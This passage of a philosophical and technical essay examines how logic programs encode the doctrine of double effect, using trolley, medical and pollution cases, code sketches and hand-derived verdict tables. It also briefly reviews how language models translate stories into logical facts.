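The program does part of the moral reasoning that would otherwise fall to the programmer, as Berreby and colleagues intended. It derives all 24 verdicts, and derives them again after the change from values to rights. In the earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya, the label `i_kill` already contained the judgement that a constraint then enforced. In Berreby and colleagues' program, no label marks a death as a means or a treatment as forbidden. The fact that killing is unhelpful applies equally to all three treatments, so the program needs the causal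 trace to distinguish Gamma from Beta.

The programmer still chooses which values or rights matter, how much they weigh, whom an event involves and which events display a value. In the 2017 code, for example, the programmer specifies that `cure` displays helpfulness and that `kill` displays the opposite. Berreby and colleagues had objected to the "action-specific statements" in Pereira and Saptawijaya's program, and their own statements are reusable because they concern events that several actions can share. However, the programmer still enters the moral judgement by hand.

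They also describe the action and causal models as giving an "entirely ethics-free understanding of the world". The printed code does not keep ethics fully separate, because it records the display of a value with the same `effect` predicate as physical changes. Helpfulness therefore becomes a fluent in the simulation. By the printed rules, it starts to hold when the treatment cures somebody and persists until a killing ends it. No event has helpfulness as a precondition, so it does not change what happens to the patients, but the moral labels are in the same list of facts as the description of the world.

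The French version separates them. It gives the display of a value its own predicate and derives it from ordinary effects:

```
displays(E,X,helpfulness)      :- effect(E,neg(sick(X))).
displays(E,X,neg(helpfulness)) :- effect(E,neg(alive(X))).
```

Any event that ends an illness now counts as helpful, including the transplant, which this version represents as a separate event. The program also calculates the numbers of cures and deaths, which the 2017 programmer typed in. It divides the patients into 20 groups of five, each with one of six variants of the disease, and the programmer states only which variants a treatment cures and which it makes fatal. The program derives the transplants from a precondition fact, that the donor must be dead. These facts are easier to check, because a doctor could confirm or deny each of them without holding any view on double effect.

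In the same article, Berreby and colleagues say that when values define the Good, the theory of the Good is minimal and depends mainly on how the values are specified. They also give a narrower description of the mistake they want to avoid, which is building moral information into the general reasoning without making it explicit. The program meets this narrower goal much better than the original one, because a reader can find the weight given to helpfulness and object to it. In 2021, *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* also aimed to specify what information each principle needs beyond the factual description of events.

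The French article's criticism of a logic that Lorini published in 2012 is a harder test of the article's own program. In Lorini's logic, each possible world has a degree of desirability and ideality, and decisions depend entirely on these values. Berreby and colleagues object that Lorini does not discuss how the values relate to what happens in those worlds, and that the core of a formalised ethics would lie in determining them. Their own two rules for helpfulness do link the value to illness and death. But the program includes no justification for choosing helpfulness over a right to life, or for letting one cure offset one death, and those choices decide whether the doctrine permits Alpha, Beta, both or neither.

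## Goals and intentions inferred from causal position

The means rule searches the causal trace for a harm that leads to a benefit, without referring to what the agent wants. Berreby and colleagues defend this by equating means with intention, and add that the two conditions are equivalent in a program "unless intentions are explicitly modelled".

Under the merged rule, agents intend every harm they use as a means and no other harm. The second part is hard to reconcile with Philippa Foot's account. In a passage of her 1967 paper reprinted by the philosophy project Women in Parenthesis (2020), she writes that people strictly intend what they aim at, whether as an end or as a means. The merged rule leaves out ends. Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes and the 2017 LIP6 paper follows almost word for word, has separate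 conditions for ends and means.

*Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) defends a definition that is closer to the LIP6 rule. Under this definition, an agent intends an effect if it is the agent's end, or if the agent believes it belongs to the causal sequence that will result in that end. The LIP6 rule also uses a causal sequence, but it accepts any good event in place of the agent's end and uses the actual trace in place of the agent's beliefs. Saptawijaya and Pereira's agent in the fog, who mistakes a looped track for a straight one, would therefore get the same verdict as someone who knew about the loop.

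### The aim fact

The 2017 program does have a fact about goals. `aim(A,E)` states that the aim of action `A` is to bring about event `E`, and in the medical dilemma the programmer states that the doctor gives each treatment in order to cure. None of the three double-effect rules uses this fact. Only the rule for Kant's ban on using people merely as means does, shown here with its conditions reordered:

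```
imp(kant,A) :- cons(S,A,T,E), effect(E,involves(X)),
               not aim(A,E), act(A).
```

An action is impermissible if it causes an event that involves people and is not the action's aim. All three treatments are impermissible under this rule, because each kills some patients and leaves others ill, and the doctor aims at neither outcome.

The Kantian rule doesn't check whether an aim is morally acceptable. Suppose the programmer adds that the doctor also aims to kill the 20 patients who die under Alpha and to leave the other 65 ill. Every event that involves people is then an aim, so the rule permits Alpha. Berreby and colleagues don't report running this case, but the result follows from the rule as printed. Double effect should instead condemn the action because it aims at harm.

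The predicate `aim(A,E)` also has no argument for the agent, although another predicate, `performs(S,D,A,T)`, records which agent `D` performs an action. The encoding therefore has to assign the same aims to two people who do the same thing for opposite reasons.

In the 2018 program, the name of each action includes its agent, but aims only determine which runs of a story the program considers, before any causal reasoning. Paul, who finds the injured driver, "aims to do some good", so Berreby and colleagues start only from runs that result in some good. For both a rescuer and a murderer at the switch, the program would select the run in which the train changes tracks, and the trace would be the same.

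### The malicious switch

Suppose an agent throws the switch only to kill his enemy on the side track, and does not care what happens to the five workmen. Someone trying to save the workmen would throw the switch in the same way and at the same moment, with the same results.

The 2015 rules permit the murderer's action on the same grounds as the rescuer's, because the programmer cannot encode what the agent wants and the two agents' programs are therefore identical. The paper does not discuss a malicious agent, but this verdict follows from its printed rules.

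Someone who kills out of malice violates the doctrine as Mangan words it, because he intends the bad effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the doctrine more narrowly, as addressing agents who pursue good ends and want to know what they may do to promote them. On this reading, the doctrine distinguishes harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end from harm as a means to one, so it does not cover malicious killing.

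On that reading, the means rule gives the correct result, but the program still permits the act by default. Adding the ban on purely harmful actions would not prohibit the murderer's act if the program counts the rescue of the five as a good effect.

### The loop

In the malicious switch case, the agent intends a harm that is not a means. Judith Jarvis Thomson's loop case, from 1985, raises the opposite possibility, that a harm is a means but is not intended. In this case, the side track loops back to the five people. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, explains that the trolley would go round and kill them if it did not hit the one person and stop. Pruss (2022), in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*, specifies that this person is big enough to stop it.

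Thomson thought that anyone who diverted the trolley in the loop case would seem to intend the collision, so the doctrine would forbid diverting it. But diverting it seemed permissible to her, just as it does without the loop. She asked what difference an extra bit of track could make, and concluded that we should give up the doctrine.

In the 2015 program, the extra bit of track is one effect fact, which replaces the fact that would have sent the train on to `side(4)`:

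```
effect(run(side(3)), on(train, main(4))).
```

Worked through by hand, the printed rules then give the following trace, assuming the extra priority fact that the published switch trace also needs:

```
switch        -> crash(walker)
switch        -| crash(five)
crash(walker) -| crash(five)
```

The new last line makes the collision with the walker a bad event that prevents another bad event, so the means rule, which already forbade the push, now forbids throwing the switch too. Since the choice rule requires one of the two actions, the program has no answer set.

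The walker's body stops the train before it reaches the extra track, so the loop run and the ordinary switch run contain the same events at the same times, including the same person's death. The verdicts differ only because of where the train would have gone had it not stopped.

Whether the program is wrong about the loop depends on how reliable Thomson's intuition is. Liao later ran experiments on the case with Alex Wiegmann, Joshua Alexander and Gerard Vong. In a summary quoted in Improbable Research's *Quoth the philosopher* (2013), he reports that people's intuitions about the loop vary with the context in which they consider it. He and his colleagues argue that this undermines the use of those intuitions as evidence. A defender of the doctrine could then accept the program's verdict and reject Thomson's.

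### Triple effect

Frances Kamm uses her doctrine of triple effect to permit the diversion while still treating intention as important. The doctrine relies on the difference between acting *because* an effect will occur and acting *in order that* it occurs.

Kamm gives the example of a party. The hosts want to have fun, but they would not hold the party if they had to clean up alone. They expect their guests to feel indebted and help. They hold the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. The example also counts against a common test, which says that people intend an effect if they would refuse to act without it. The hosts would not hold the party if the guests wouldn't feel indebted, yet on Kamm's view they don't intend the indebtedness.

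Kamm finds the same structure in the Loop case. The trolley is heading for the five from the front. Diverting it removes this threat but creates a second, because the trolley will now approach them from the other direction. The agent diverts the trolley to remove the first threat, and is willing to do so because the collision with the one person on the loop will remove the second.

She supports this with three marks of intention drawn from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People who intend an outcome look for means to it, try another way if the first fails, and rule out plans that conflict with it. The agent at the loop need not do any of these things. He has not been looking for ways to hit the man. If the trolley were going to jump over the man, the agent need not be willing to give it the extra push that would make it hit him. The agent could also divert the trolley and then, without inconsistency,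 try to pull the man off the track.

Liao doubts that the agent's goal is to stop the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*. Being hit from behind would be just as lethal, so the agent has the same reason to prevent it. The natural description of his goal is to keep the trolley from hitting the five at all, and the collision with the one is a means to that.

He also argues that the first two of Bratman's marks, as Kamm uses them, are too demanding. Suppose your mortal enemy asks you to pass the nuts at a party, and you notice that the tray contains nuts to which he is fatally allergic. You pass it to him, intending his death, even though you have not searched for ways to kill him and do not plan to try again if he declines.

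Liao questions whether Kamm's distinction would matter morally even if it applied to the loop. Someone might invite a rich friend to an expensive restaurant for the pleasure of his company, but only because he will insist on paying. This person does not invite the friend in order to make him pay, but still takes advantage of him. The agent at the loop seems to take advantage of the man on the track in the same way, and not even partly for the man's own good.

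In 2015, Berreby and colleagues named triple effect as a theory they hoped to study once they could express intentionality. Their trace already contains a difference that might be used instead. In the loop case, throwing the switch itself prevents the collision with the five by taking the train off the main track, whereas the push prevents nothing by itself. A programmer could therefore add `not prevents(A,E2)` to the cause-prevent rule to exempt any action that itself prevents the bad event. Under the 2015 definitions, the revised rule would permit the diversion and still forbid the push, without any fact about intention.

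This exemption has the weakness that Liao finds in Kamm's argument. The program derives that the switch prevents the five deaths only because the walker's body stops the train. If the loop were empty, the train would go round it and kill the five, and the program would no longer derive that the switch prevented anything.

Liao mentions another way to permit the diversion. The philosopher Warren Quinn suggests that using people harmfully may not be forbidden outright but may require a larger benefit to justify it. A programmer could encode this by multiplying the weight of a harm that is a means, say by three. One death would then count as three against the five lives saved, and the program would permit the diversion. But the numbers are the same on the bridge, so it would permit the push too.

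### Judging the act without the agent

The merged rule has the practical advantage that it can be applied without finding out what the agent was thinking. It also avoids a known bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. Suppose an agent diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Observers may say that the agent intended the workman's death, but deny this of someone who diverts the trolley to save five people. The death has the same causal position in both cases, so the LIP6 trace classifies it as a side effect in both. The agent who saves the flower can then be condemned only under the proportionality condition.

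There is also a philosophical defence in Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon's argument that the permissibility of an act does not depend on the agent's intention. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon’s Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes one of their cases, in which a dying patient in great pain wants the only drug that will bring relief, but the drug will also cause death. Thomson and Scanlon find it implausible that the doctor may give the drug if the doctor intends to relieve the pain directly, but not if the doctor intends to relieve it by killing the patient.

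In the other example, an air force commander asks the prime minister whether a raid is permissible. The raid will destroy a munitions plant and kill civilians, and the deaths will probably undermine public support for the war. The prime minister would not reply that the answer depends on what the commander intends.

Scanlon thinks intentions still matter morally because they affect blame and what he calls the meaning of an action, which is what the agent's reasons signify for other people. This makes the program's verdict on the malicious switch look reasonable, since throwing the switch is permissible even though the man who throws it is a would-be murderer. The thesis *A Defence of the Doctrine of Double Effect* makes a similar distinction between an agent's moral worth and an act's permissibility, but uses it to defend the doctrine.

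But the raid also shows a problem with the merged rule. The deaths lead to a good event if the programmer records that they weaken support for the war and so hasten its end, and marks that end as good. Under the printed rules, the program then forbids the raid, even for a commander who wants only to destroy the plant. It gives every commander the same answer, as Thomson and Scanlon would want, but only because it treats a useful result of the civilian deaths as though every commander were pursuing it. If the programmer left out the effect on public opinion, the program would permit the same raid with the same number of deaths, provided it was proportionate.

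Several philosophers have replied to Thomson and Scanlon. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that their objection misunderstands the role of intention in the doctrine, and he reformulates the doctrine using a distinction between types (kinds of thing) and tokens (particular instances). *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* argues that intention matters because permissibility depends partly on how an action forms the agent's character. Ralph Wedgwood, whose reply Wołk discusses, objects that Scanlon fails to distinguish intention from motivation, which also includes desires, emotions and beliefs.

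Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's reply compares two bombers. One kills civilians solely to end the war and ignores the money she will make from the raid. The other destroys an ammunition factory solely for the money and has no concern for the civilians who will die. The merged rule forbids the first raid and can permit the second, which matches Scanlon's verdicts. According to Wołk, Lippert-Rasmussen holds that double effect would condemn both and that Scanlon's explanation of the difference is ad hoc.

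Wołk sides with Scanlon but concludes that the criticism applies only to an absolutist doctrine in which intention alone determines whether an act is permissible. His own examples show that intention also has a practical role. The American Medical Association accepts pain relief that may hasten death if the goal is to relieve suffering and not to cause death. A program with only the merged rule could not apply that guideline as written, because it cannot represent the doctor's goal.

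### A rule that reads the aim

A programmer could give the doctrine a goal by adding an agent to the aim fact and writing rules that use it. None of the LIP6 papers discussed here contains such rules. A sketch in the notation of the 2017 program, with a simplified relation for prevention, might be:

```
% the harm is the goal
imp(aim,D,A) :- performs(S,D,A,T), aim(D,A,E), bad(E,X,M).
% the harm brings about the goal
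imp(aim,D,A) :- performs(S,D,A,T), aim(D,A,G), bad(E,X,M),
                cons(S,A,T,E), cons(S,E,T2,G).
% the harm prevents what the agent wants to avoid
imp(aim,D,A) :- performs(S,D,A,T), aim(D,A,avoid(G)), bad(E,X,M),
                cons(S,A,T,E), prevents(S,E,G).
```

The verdict now includes the agent `D` as well as the action, so a rescuer and a murderer can get different verdicts. The table compares the sketch with the merged rule only on means and intention. All the verdicts were worked out by hand.

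| Case | Stated aim | Merged rule | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, rescuer | The train does not hit the five | Permits | Permits |
| Switch, murderer | The train hits the one | Permits | Forbids |
| Push | The train does not hit the five | Forbids | Forbids |
| Loop | The train does not hit the five | Forbids | Forbids |
| Loop, as Kamm describes it | The train does not hit the five from the front | Forbids | Permits |

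The sketch corrects the verdict on the murderer and also covers harm done for a goal that is not morally good. If someone kills an uncle to inherit his money, and no right or value makes the inheritance good, the merged rule does not apply because the chain does not end in a good event. The sketch still covers this case because it depends only on the killer's aim.

The program still uses the trace to determine whether the collision serves the rescuer's aim, which is the same in the ordinary switch case and in the loop. But the last two rows differ only in how the programmer words the goal. For Kamm's version, the programmer has to split the collision with the five into two events, one from the front and one from behind, and state that the agent wants to avoid the first. The dispute between Kamm and Liao then becomes a choice between two hand-written facts. Diverting the train onto an empty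 loop would also achieve the aim in the last row, but the train would then kill the five from behind. This supports Liao's view that nobody at the switch has that aim.

If the programmer forgets to add the fact that states an aim, none of the three rules applies, and the program permits the push. Berreby and colleagues want their framework to judge other agents as well as guide its own, but someone would have to infer those agents' aims from evidence. Systems with a logical operator for intention also depend on someone to supply the aims.

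Stating a goal may not be enough. The commander who bombs the munitions plant presumably wants to end the war, and so does one who bombs it to demoralise the population by killing civilians. If the programmer gives both commanders the goal of ending the war, and the deaths help to end it, the sketch forbids both raids. To distinguish them, the programmer would have to state whether each commander's plan for ending the war includes the deaths. The program would then contain a hand-written statement that the killing is intentional, which is what Berreby and colleagues objected to in `i_kill`.

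## How the description of an event changes the verdict

The LIP6 means rule applies whenever an action causes a bad event that brings about a good event or prevents another bad one, so no one has to state what the commander's plan includes. But the programmer decides what counts as one event, and in the push case that decision can reverse the verdict.

### Splitting the collision

In the code that Berreby and colleagues printed in 2015, a single event, `crash`, both stops the train and kills whoever is in front of it. A programmer could replace it with two automatic events, a hit that stops the train and injures the person, and a death that follows from the injury:

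```
precondition(on(train,B), hit(G,B)).
precondition(on(G,B),     hit(G,B)).
effect(hit(G,B), neg(on(train,B))).
effect(hit(G,B), injured(G)).
priority(hit(G,B), run(B)).

precondition(injured(G), die(G)).
precondition(alive(G),   die(G)).
effect(die(G), neg(alive(G))).
```

The `alive(G)` precondition keeps the death from repeating at every later time step. The weight, which is the number of people in the group, is now assigned to a death instead of a crash. The tracks, the people, the rights and the double-effect rules are unchanged.

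After the push, the train still stops on `main(2)` at time 2 and the five workmen still live. The only difference in the simulation is that the onlooker dies one step later. The causal trace is now:

```
push -> on(onlooker, main(2)) -> hit(onlooker, main(2))
     -> injured(onlooker) -> die(onlooker)

hit(onlooker, main(2)) -| die(five)
```

The hit prevents the workmen's deaths, but the program classes it as indifferent because it does not end any right. The onlooker's death is undesirable, but it prevents nothing, because no event that threatens the workmen depends on the onlooker being alive. The trace therefore no longer contains a single event that is both undesirable and useful, which the means rule requires.

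The push also passes the conditions on the nature of the act and on proportionality, as it did before the split. In the later French version, the proportionality condition would compare one death with five. The switch passes as before, so the solver returns two answer sets and the agent may do either. Berreby and colleagues do not report a version with this split, but the result follows from their printed rules.

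The new description is hard to call false. The onlooker's body stops the train, and people sometimes survive an impact for a while. If the onlooker survived altogether, the five would be just as safe. In the lit fuse example discussed earlier, the change of description had the opposite effect, because merging a death and a rescue into one blast turned a side effect into a means.

The verdict of Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test also depends on which event the programmer names as the harm to block. If the programmer names the hit, the harm is a means, because without the hit the train runs on and kills the five. Naming the death instead makes the harm a side effect, because the five survive even without the death.

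### The closeness problem

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, discusses an early form of it that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised about craniotomy, in which a surgeon crushes a child's skull during labour because the mother will otherwise die. Defenders of the doctrine forbade the operation because, they held, the surgeon directly intends the child's death. Hart replied that the death is not strictly a means to saving the mother, and that by the doctrine's own terms it is a foreseen side effect.

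Foot thinks Hart's reading of the doctrine's language is reasonable but would make nonsense of the doctrine. In her example, a fat man is stuck in the exit of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as floodwater rises, and they have a stick of dynamite. On Hart's reading, they could blow him up and explain that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces".

She replies that crushing the skull and killing the child are the same event under two descriptions, so nobody can aim at one and merely foresee the other. She adds that even if they are two events, they are much too close for the doctrine to separate them. She asks what the criterion of closeness should be but leaves the question open.

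The 2015 program treats two effects as close enough if the programmer has attached them to the same event, although Berreby and colleagues don't present this as a criterion. The means rule tests whether an event is bad and whether it is useful, but not whether the same effect makes it both. The original program therefore matches Foot's first reply, and the version with a separate hit and death matches Hart's position. Neither version has a label for intention, so a reader who checked only the moral facts would miss the difference.

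Jonathan Bennett made a similar argument about terror bombing. The bomber's plan requires the enemy to believe that the civilians are dead. If they only seemed dead until the war was over, the plan would work just as well, so their actual deaths are not a means to anything. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the general worry that what looks like an intended bad effect may really be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one. The hit is a neutral effect of this kind. According to FitzPatrick's *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* (2006), Bennett and others concluded that people apply the distinction arbitrarily. The two versions of the push support that charge, at least against a program whose programmer chooses the events.

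### Which solutions fit into a rule

Hart's strict reading is easy to encode. The rule would forbid an action only when the violation itself, the fluent `neg(alive(onlooker))`, leads to the rescue, rather than when a bad event does. No event in the 2015 program has that fluent as a precondition, so this rule would permit the push even with the original crash.

The strict rule would still forbid some actions, such as Gamma in the French version of the medical dilemma, where a transplant has the donor's death as a precondition and so the death itself leads to the cure. But Bennett's argument applies here too, because the recipient needs the organ, not the death. If the programmer instead made the organ's removal the precondition and the donor's death an effect of that removal, the strict rule would permit Gamma.

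One way to encode closeness is to treat an event as bad if it leads to a bad event. The hit would then count as bad, so the program would again forbid the push, but it would also forbid throwing the switch. Throwing the switch leads to one death and prevents the other five, and since every event in the 2015 program is its own consequence, the rule would class it as a bad means to the rescue. Counting only deaths that follow within a few time steps wouldn't reliably fix this, because a programmer can add steps between the event and the death.

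Warren Quinn's proposal in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) is more promising. He revises the doctrine in response to Hart and Bennett. His version counts against any choice in which the agent directly intends to affect someone in a way that will harm them, whether or not the agent intends the harm. He argues that such choices are harder to justify because the agent presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. In the push case, the agent needs the onlooker to be in front of the train, and being there kills the onlooker.

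Pruss (2020) restates the proposal more narrowly. In his version, it is wrong to intentionally cause an effect on an innocent person if that effect is a harm and the agent foresees that it will result in death. Crushing a skull is already a harm, so this rules out the craniotomy. Pruss says it also rules out blowing up the man in the cave.

Pruss's formulation requires the useful event to be harmful in itself. A programmer could meet this requirement with the existing means rule by listing a right not to be injured and recording that the hit ends it. The hit would then be both undesirable and useful, and the program would forbid the push. But the programmer could also split the hit into a contact that stops the train and a wound that follows. The contact would violate no right, so the program would permit the push again.

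Quinn's own formulation is harder to evade because it only requires the useful event to involve the victim. A sketch in the notation of the 2015 program, covering only benefits that consist in preventing something bad, might be:

```
involves(E,G) :- precondition(on(G,B),E), group(G).
kills(E,G)    :- effect(E,neg(alive(G))).

impermissible(A,T) :- occurs(A,T), consequence(A,E1), involves(E1,G),
                      consequence(E1,E3), kills(E3,G),
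                      prevents(E1,E2), undesirable(E2).
```

An event involves a group if it can occur only if the group is in a certain place. The last rule forbids an action that causes such an event if the event leads to the group's death and prevents something bad. The hit can occur only if the onlooker is on the track. It kills the onlooker and saves the five, so the rule forbids the push. The collision with the walker prevents nothing, so the rule permits the switch.

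Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, raise the problem of closeness against Quinn's version as well. A programmer can construct a form of this objection by describing the onlooker as an obstacle:

```
effect(push(G,B), blocked(B)).
precondition(blocked(B),  halt(B)).
precondition(on(train,B), halt(B)).
effect(halt(B), neg(on(train,B))).
```

If `halt` takes priority over `run`, and the hit injures the onlooker but no longer affects the train, the halt saves the five. It requires a blocked track and involves no person. The agent could then claim that it needed only a heavy object and that the object happened to be a person.

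The table compares the three rules. All the verdicts come from working through the rules by hand, and they concern only means.

| Description of the case | Printed means rule | Strict rule | Quinn's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Push: one crash | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| Push: hit, then death | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Push: hit, then death, with a right not to be injured | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
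| Push: contact, then wound, then death, with the same right | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Push: the track is blocked and the train halts | Permits | Permits | Permits |

Quinn's rule gives the usual verdict in every row but the last, where the programmer has to treat the obstacle and the onlooker as separate even though they are the same. A reviewer could catch this separation more easily than one between an impact and a death, because in the facts for the push, the same action blocks the track and puts a person there.

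The sketched rule also forbids too much. Suppose a fire chief orders a volunteer to open a door, which lets five people escape but also lets in flames that kill the volunteer. Opening the door requires the volunteer to be there, so the sketched rule forbids the order, while the printed rule permits it if the fatal burns are a separate event. Quinn's reason for his version seems much weaker here, since the volunteer has agreed to help. The program would need another hand-written fact to record that consent.

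Foot instead gave up the doctrine and replaced it with a distinction between a negative duty not to injure people and a usually weaker positive duty to help them. Splitting the crash would not affect a rule based on injury, because the push leads to the onlooker's death in both versions.

But Foot's distinction doesn't separate switch from push as the LIP6 group describes them. In her original case, the agent is driving the runaway tram, so he will injure people on either track and should injure as few as possible. The LIP6 agent isn't driving, and both actions injure one person to help five. Foot says choices of this kind are open to dispute.

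### Effects attached to the action

The condition on the nature of the act depends on how the programmer describes the action. Berreby and colleagues hold that pushing in itself is not wrong, but in their program this is true only because no right protects people from it. Three more facts would change that:

```
right(unpushed(G)).
initially(unpushed(G)).
effect(push(G,B), neg(unpushed(G))).
```

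The push now ends a right and establishes none, so it is neither desirable nor indifferent, and it fails the first condition. It fails no matter how the programmer describes the collision, which would restore the ban in the version with a separate hit and death. (This assumes a corrected version of the misprinted constraint.)

Given the same facts, the rules would forbid shoving a workman off the track to save his life. That push also ends the right, and its only other effect is to move him. The rescue comes later, when the train passes without hitting him, and the first condition doesn't count later events. None of these results is in the 2015 paper, but they follow from its rules.

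For the switch, one effect fact is enough:

```
effect(switch, neg(alive(walker))).
```

This makes the walker's death a direct effect of throwing the switch, so throwing the switch fails the first condition. It also fails the means rule, because it is now an undesirable event that prevents the collision with the workmen, and the 2015 program treats it as a consequence of itself. The program still forbids the push, so no answer set remains.

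Sarmiento and colleagues find this kind of shortcut in programs by Limarga and colleagues (2020) and Bonnemains and colleagues (2018). They say that in those programs, pulling the lever directly kills the person on the second track, and doing nothing directly kills the five. Both options would then fail the first condition and leave the agent with no permissible option, although the doctrine is supposed to help with this dilemma.

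They suggest that the shortcut seemed workable because researchers mostly studied thought experiments, which have few relevant factors, few actions and no uncertainty about outcomes. They also argue that describing a problem in enough detail is as difficult as formalising the moral principle. Their example is a decision to make a vaccine compulsory. The ethical reasoning changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and changes radically if most of those people belong to one gender or ethnic group.

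The proposed remedy, a lever that affects only the trolley's movement, doesn't determine how to divide up the events after the action. An encoding of the push that treats the hit and the death as separate events follows this advice, since the push only moves the onlooker, but the means rule as printed still permits the push.

### Stories translated by language models

If the choice of events matters this much, one option is to have a language model write the facts from an ordinary account of what happened. Recent systems can do part of this, but none of the work described here concerns double effect.

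*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that translates short stories into event-calculus facts. The stories come from bAbI, a set of 20 reasoning tasks about people moving around and handling objects. The language model Llama-3.3 70B translates each sentence separately, so "John went to the hallway" becomes `go_to(john,hallway)`. The example prompt lists the names of the available predicates. A fixed scheme then turns sentences with "be" into the start or end of a fluent, and other statements into events. A sentence's position in the story determines its time.

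A second program, ILASP, learns the rules that connect events to fluents from questions with known answers. The system solved 15 of the 20 tasks perfectly without help and two more with extra human input, at accuracies of 100% and 97.8%. Two of the three unsolved tasks depended mainly on common knowledge that the story doesn't state, such as that someone who receives a gift then has it. A trolley story may also leave necessary knowledge unstated, such as that a human body can stop a train.

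With this scheme, the writer's wording can determine which events are encoded. "The train killed the onlooker" would become one event, while "The train hit the onlooker. The onlooker died." would become two events at different times. Borroto and colleagues don't test such a pair, but the difference follows from their method. Both versions give the same answers to questions about who is alive at the end, so those questions wouldn't reveal the difference.

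Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, had language models write the rules as well. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 five times each on seven applications, including voting, negotiation, ship monitoring and clinical guidelines. They compared the generated rules with hand-written ones by checking when each fluent held. In all six applications with suitable data, at least one model achieved a perfect or almost perfect score.

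Their experiment doesn't show whether the models would choose the same events each time, because the prompts list the events before the models write any rules. It does show how a model can go wrong after someone has made that choice:

- Claude sometimes turned an "or" in the description into an "and", which made a rule too strict.
- Gemini left out the rule that clears old votes, so they could carry over into the next round.
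- GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes added a superfluous argument to a fluent.

In a double-effect program, an omission like Gemini's could change the verdict without changing who dies. For example, deleting the fact that a collision ends the train's position would do this in the original trolley program. A test that only compared the times at which people were alive would miss the mistake.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) comes closer to moral reasoning but does not represent events. It uses the model Gemma-4 31B to extract dilemmas from a text and write the competing duties as logical constraints. The prompt specifies two duties that exclude each other where possible. The model therefore states each duty directly, much as a programmer states a label, and the format does not show how a death comes about.

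Language models can translate the same premises into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", differently from one run to the next, which can change what a solver is able to prove. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), GPT-5 answered 203 problems from the FOLIO reasoning dataset three times under each of several conditions. It gave the same answer in all three runs for 93.6% of the problems in the baseline condition, but for 71.9% in a two-stage procedure. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure fell from 92.1% to 68.3%. Manual inspection showed that the models' translations of identical premises often differed, for example using "some" in one run and "all" in another.

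These figures measure agreement between answers, not between choices of events, so they don't show how often a model would split a collision into separate events. There is reason to expect those choices to vary too. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) gives three ways to formalise a statement about a student passing an exam. One relates the student to the exam, another adds grades, and a third combines the exam and the passing into a single property of the student, so the logic can no longer represent which exam the student passed. The original `crash` similarly combines an impact and a death into one event.

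*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) notes that many encodings of a text can look plausible although only a few are faithful to it. In its method, the model writes a plan in ordinary language before it writes any code. The plan lists the entities, their properties and how each statement will become a constraint. A person could check such a plan for a trolley story to see whether it treats the impact and the death as one event or two. They would still have to decide which description is right, because both are faithful to a story in which a train hits and kills someone.

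*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) accepts that a system may formalize the same text differently in different runs, possibly at different levels of abstraction, and adds that preferring the shortest version is often desirable. In the push case, the shortest version would be the single crash, because one event takes fewer lines to write than two, and the program would therefore forbid the push.

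## Harms with more than one sufficient cause

In the trolley programs, each death has one sufficient cause, because nothing else would have killed the walker if the train had missed. Many real harms have more than one. For example, two factories may each release enough waste to ruin a lake, so the lake would still be ruined if either one had stayed shut. Lawyers and philosophers call such a harm overdetermined. A program that looks for harms used as means has to decide which events caused which, and simple causal tests give the wrong answer in these cases.

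### Two factories and a lake

*Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts* (Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues, 2022) describes a village that gets its drinking water from a lake. The village's water plant fails if pollution in the lake reaches a threshold. One factory on the lake makes connected speakers, and another makes medicine that keeps some patients alive. The medicine factory normally cleans its wastewater, but its treatment unit is broken, so either factory's waste alone is now enough to leave the village without water.

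With simpler names, the events are:

| Event | Type | What must hold | What it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `make_speakers` | Action | Nothing | `jobs`, `speaker_waste` |
| `make_medicine` | Action | Nothing | `medicine`, `medicine_waste` |
| `discharge` | Automatic | `speaker_waste`, or both `medicine_waste` and `unit_broken` | `lake_polluted` |
| `plant_fault` | Automatic | `lake_polluted` | `no_water` |

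The example has two versions, which differ only in when the factories start.

| Time | Preemption | Duplication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The speaker factory starts | Both factories start |
| 1 | Its waste pollutes the lake; the medicine factory starts | Waste from both pollutes the lake |
| 2 | The water plant fails; the medicine waste reaches the lake | The water plant fails |
| 3 | The village has no water | The village has no water |

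In the preemption version, the medicine waste would have been enough to pollute the lake, but the lake was already polluted when the waste arrived. Sarmiento and colleagues therefore want the program to identify only the speaker factory as a cause. In the duplication version, they want it to identify both.

The code in the paper's appendix reverses the order of the preemption story and starts the medicine factory first. By the paper's definition, the medicine factory and its broken unit would then be causes of the harm, and the speaker factory would not. The reversal matters for an ethical program because medicine keeps people alive, while speakers only add comfort.

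### How the older rule credits the second polluter

In the 2018 program by Berreby and colleagues, an event causes a fluent if the event occurs, the fluent is among its effects, and the fluent holds one step later. The rule does not check whether the fluent already held.

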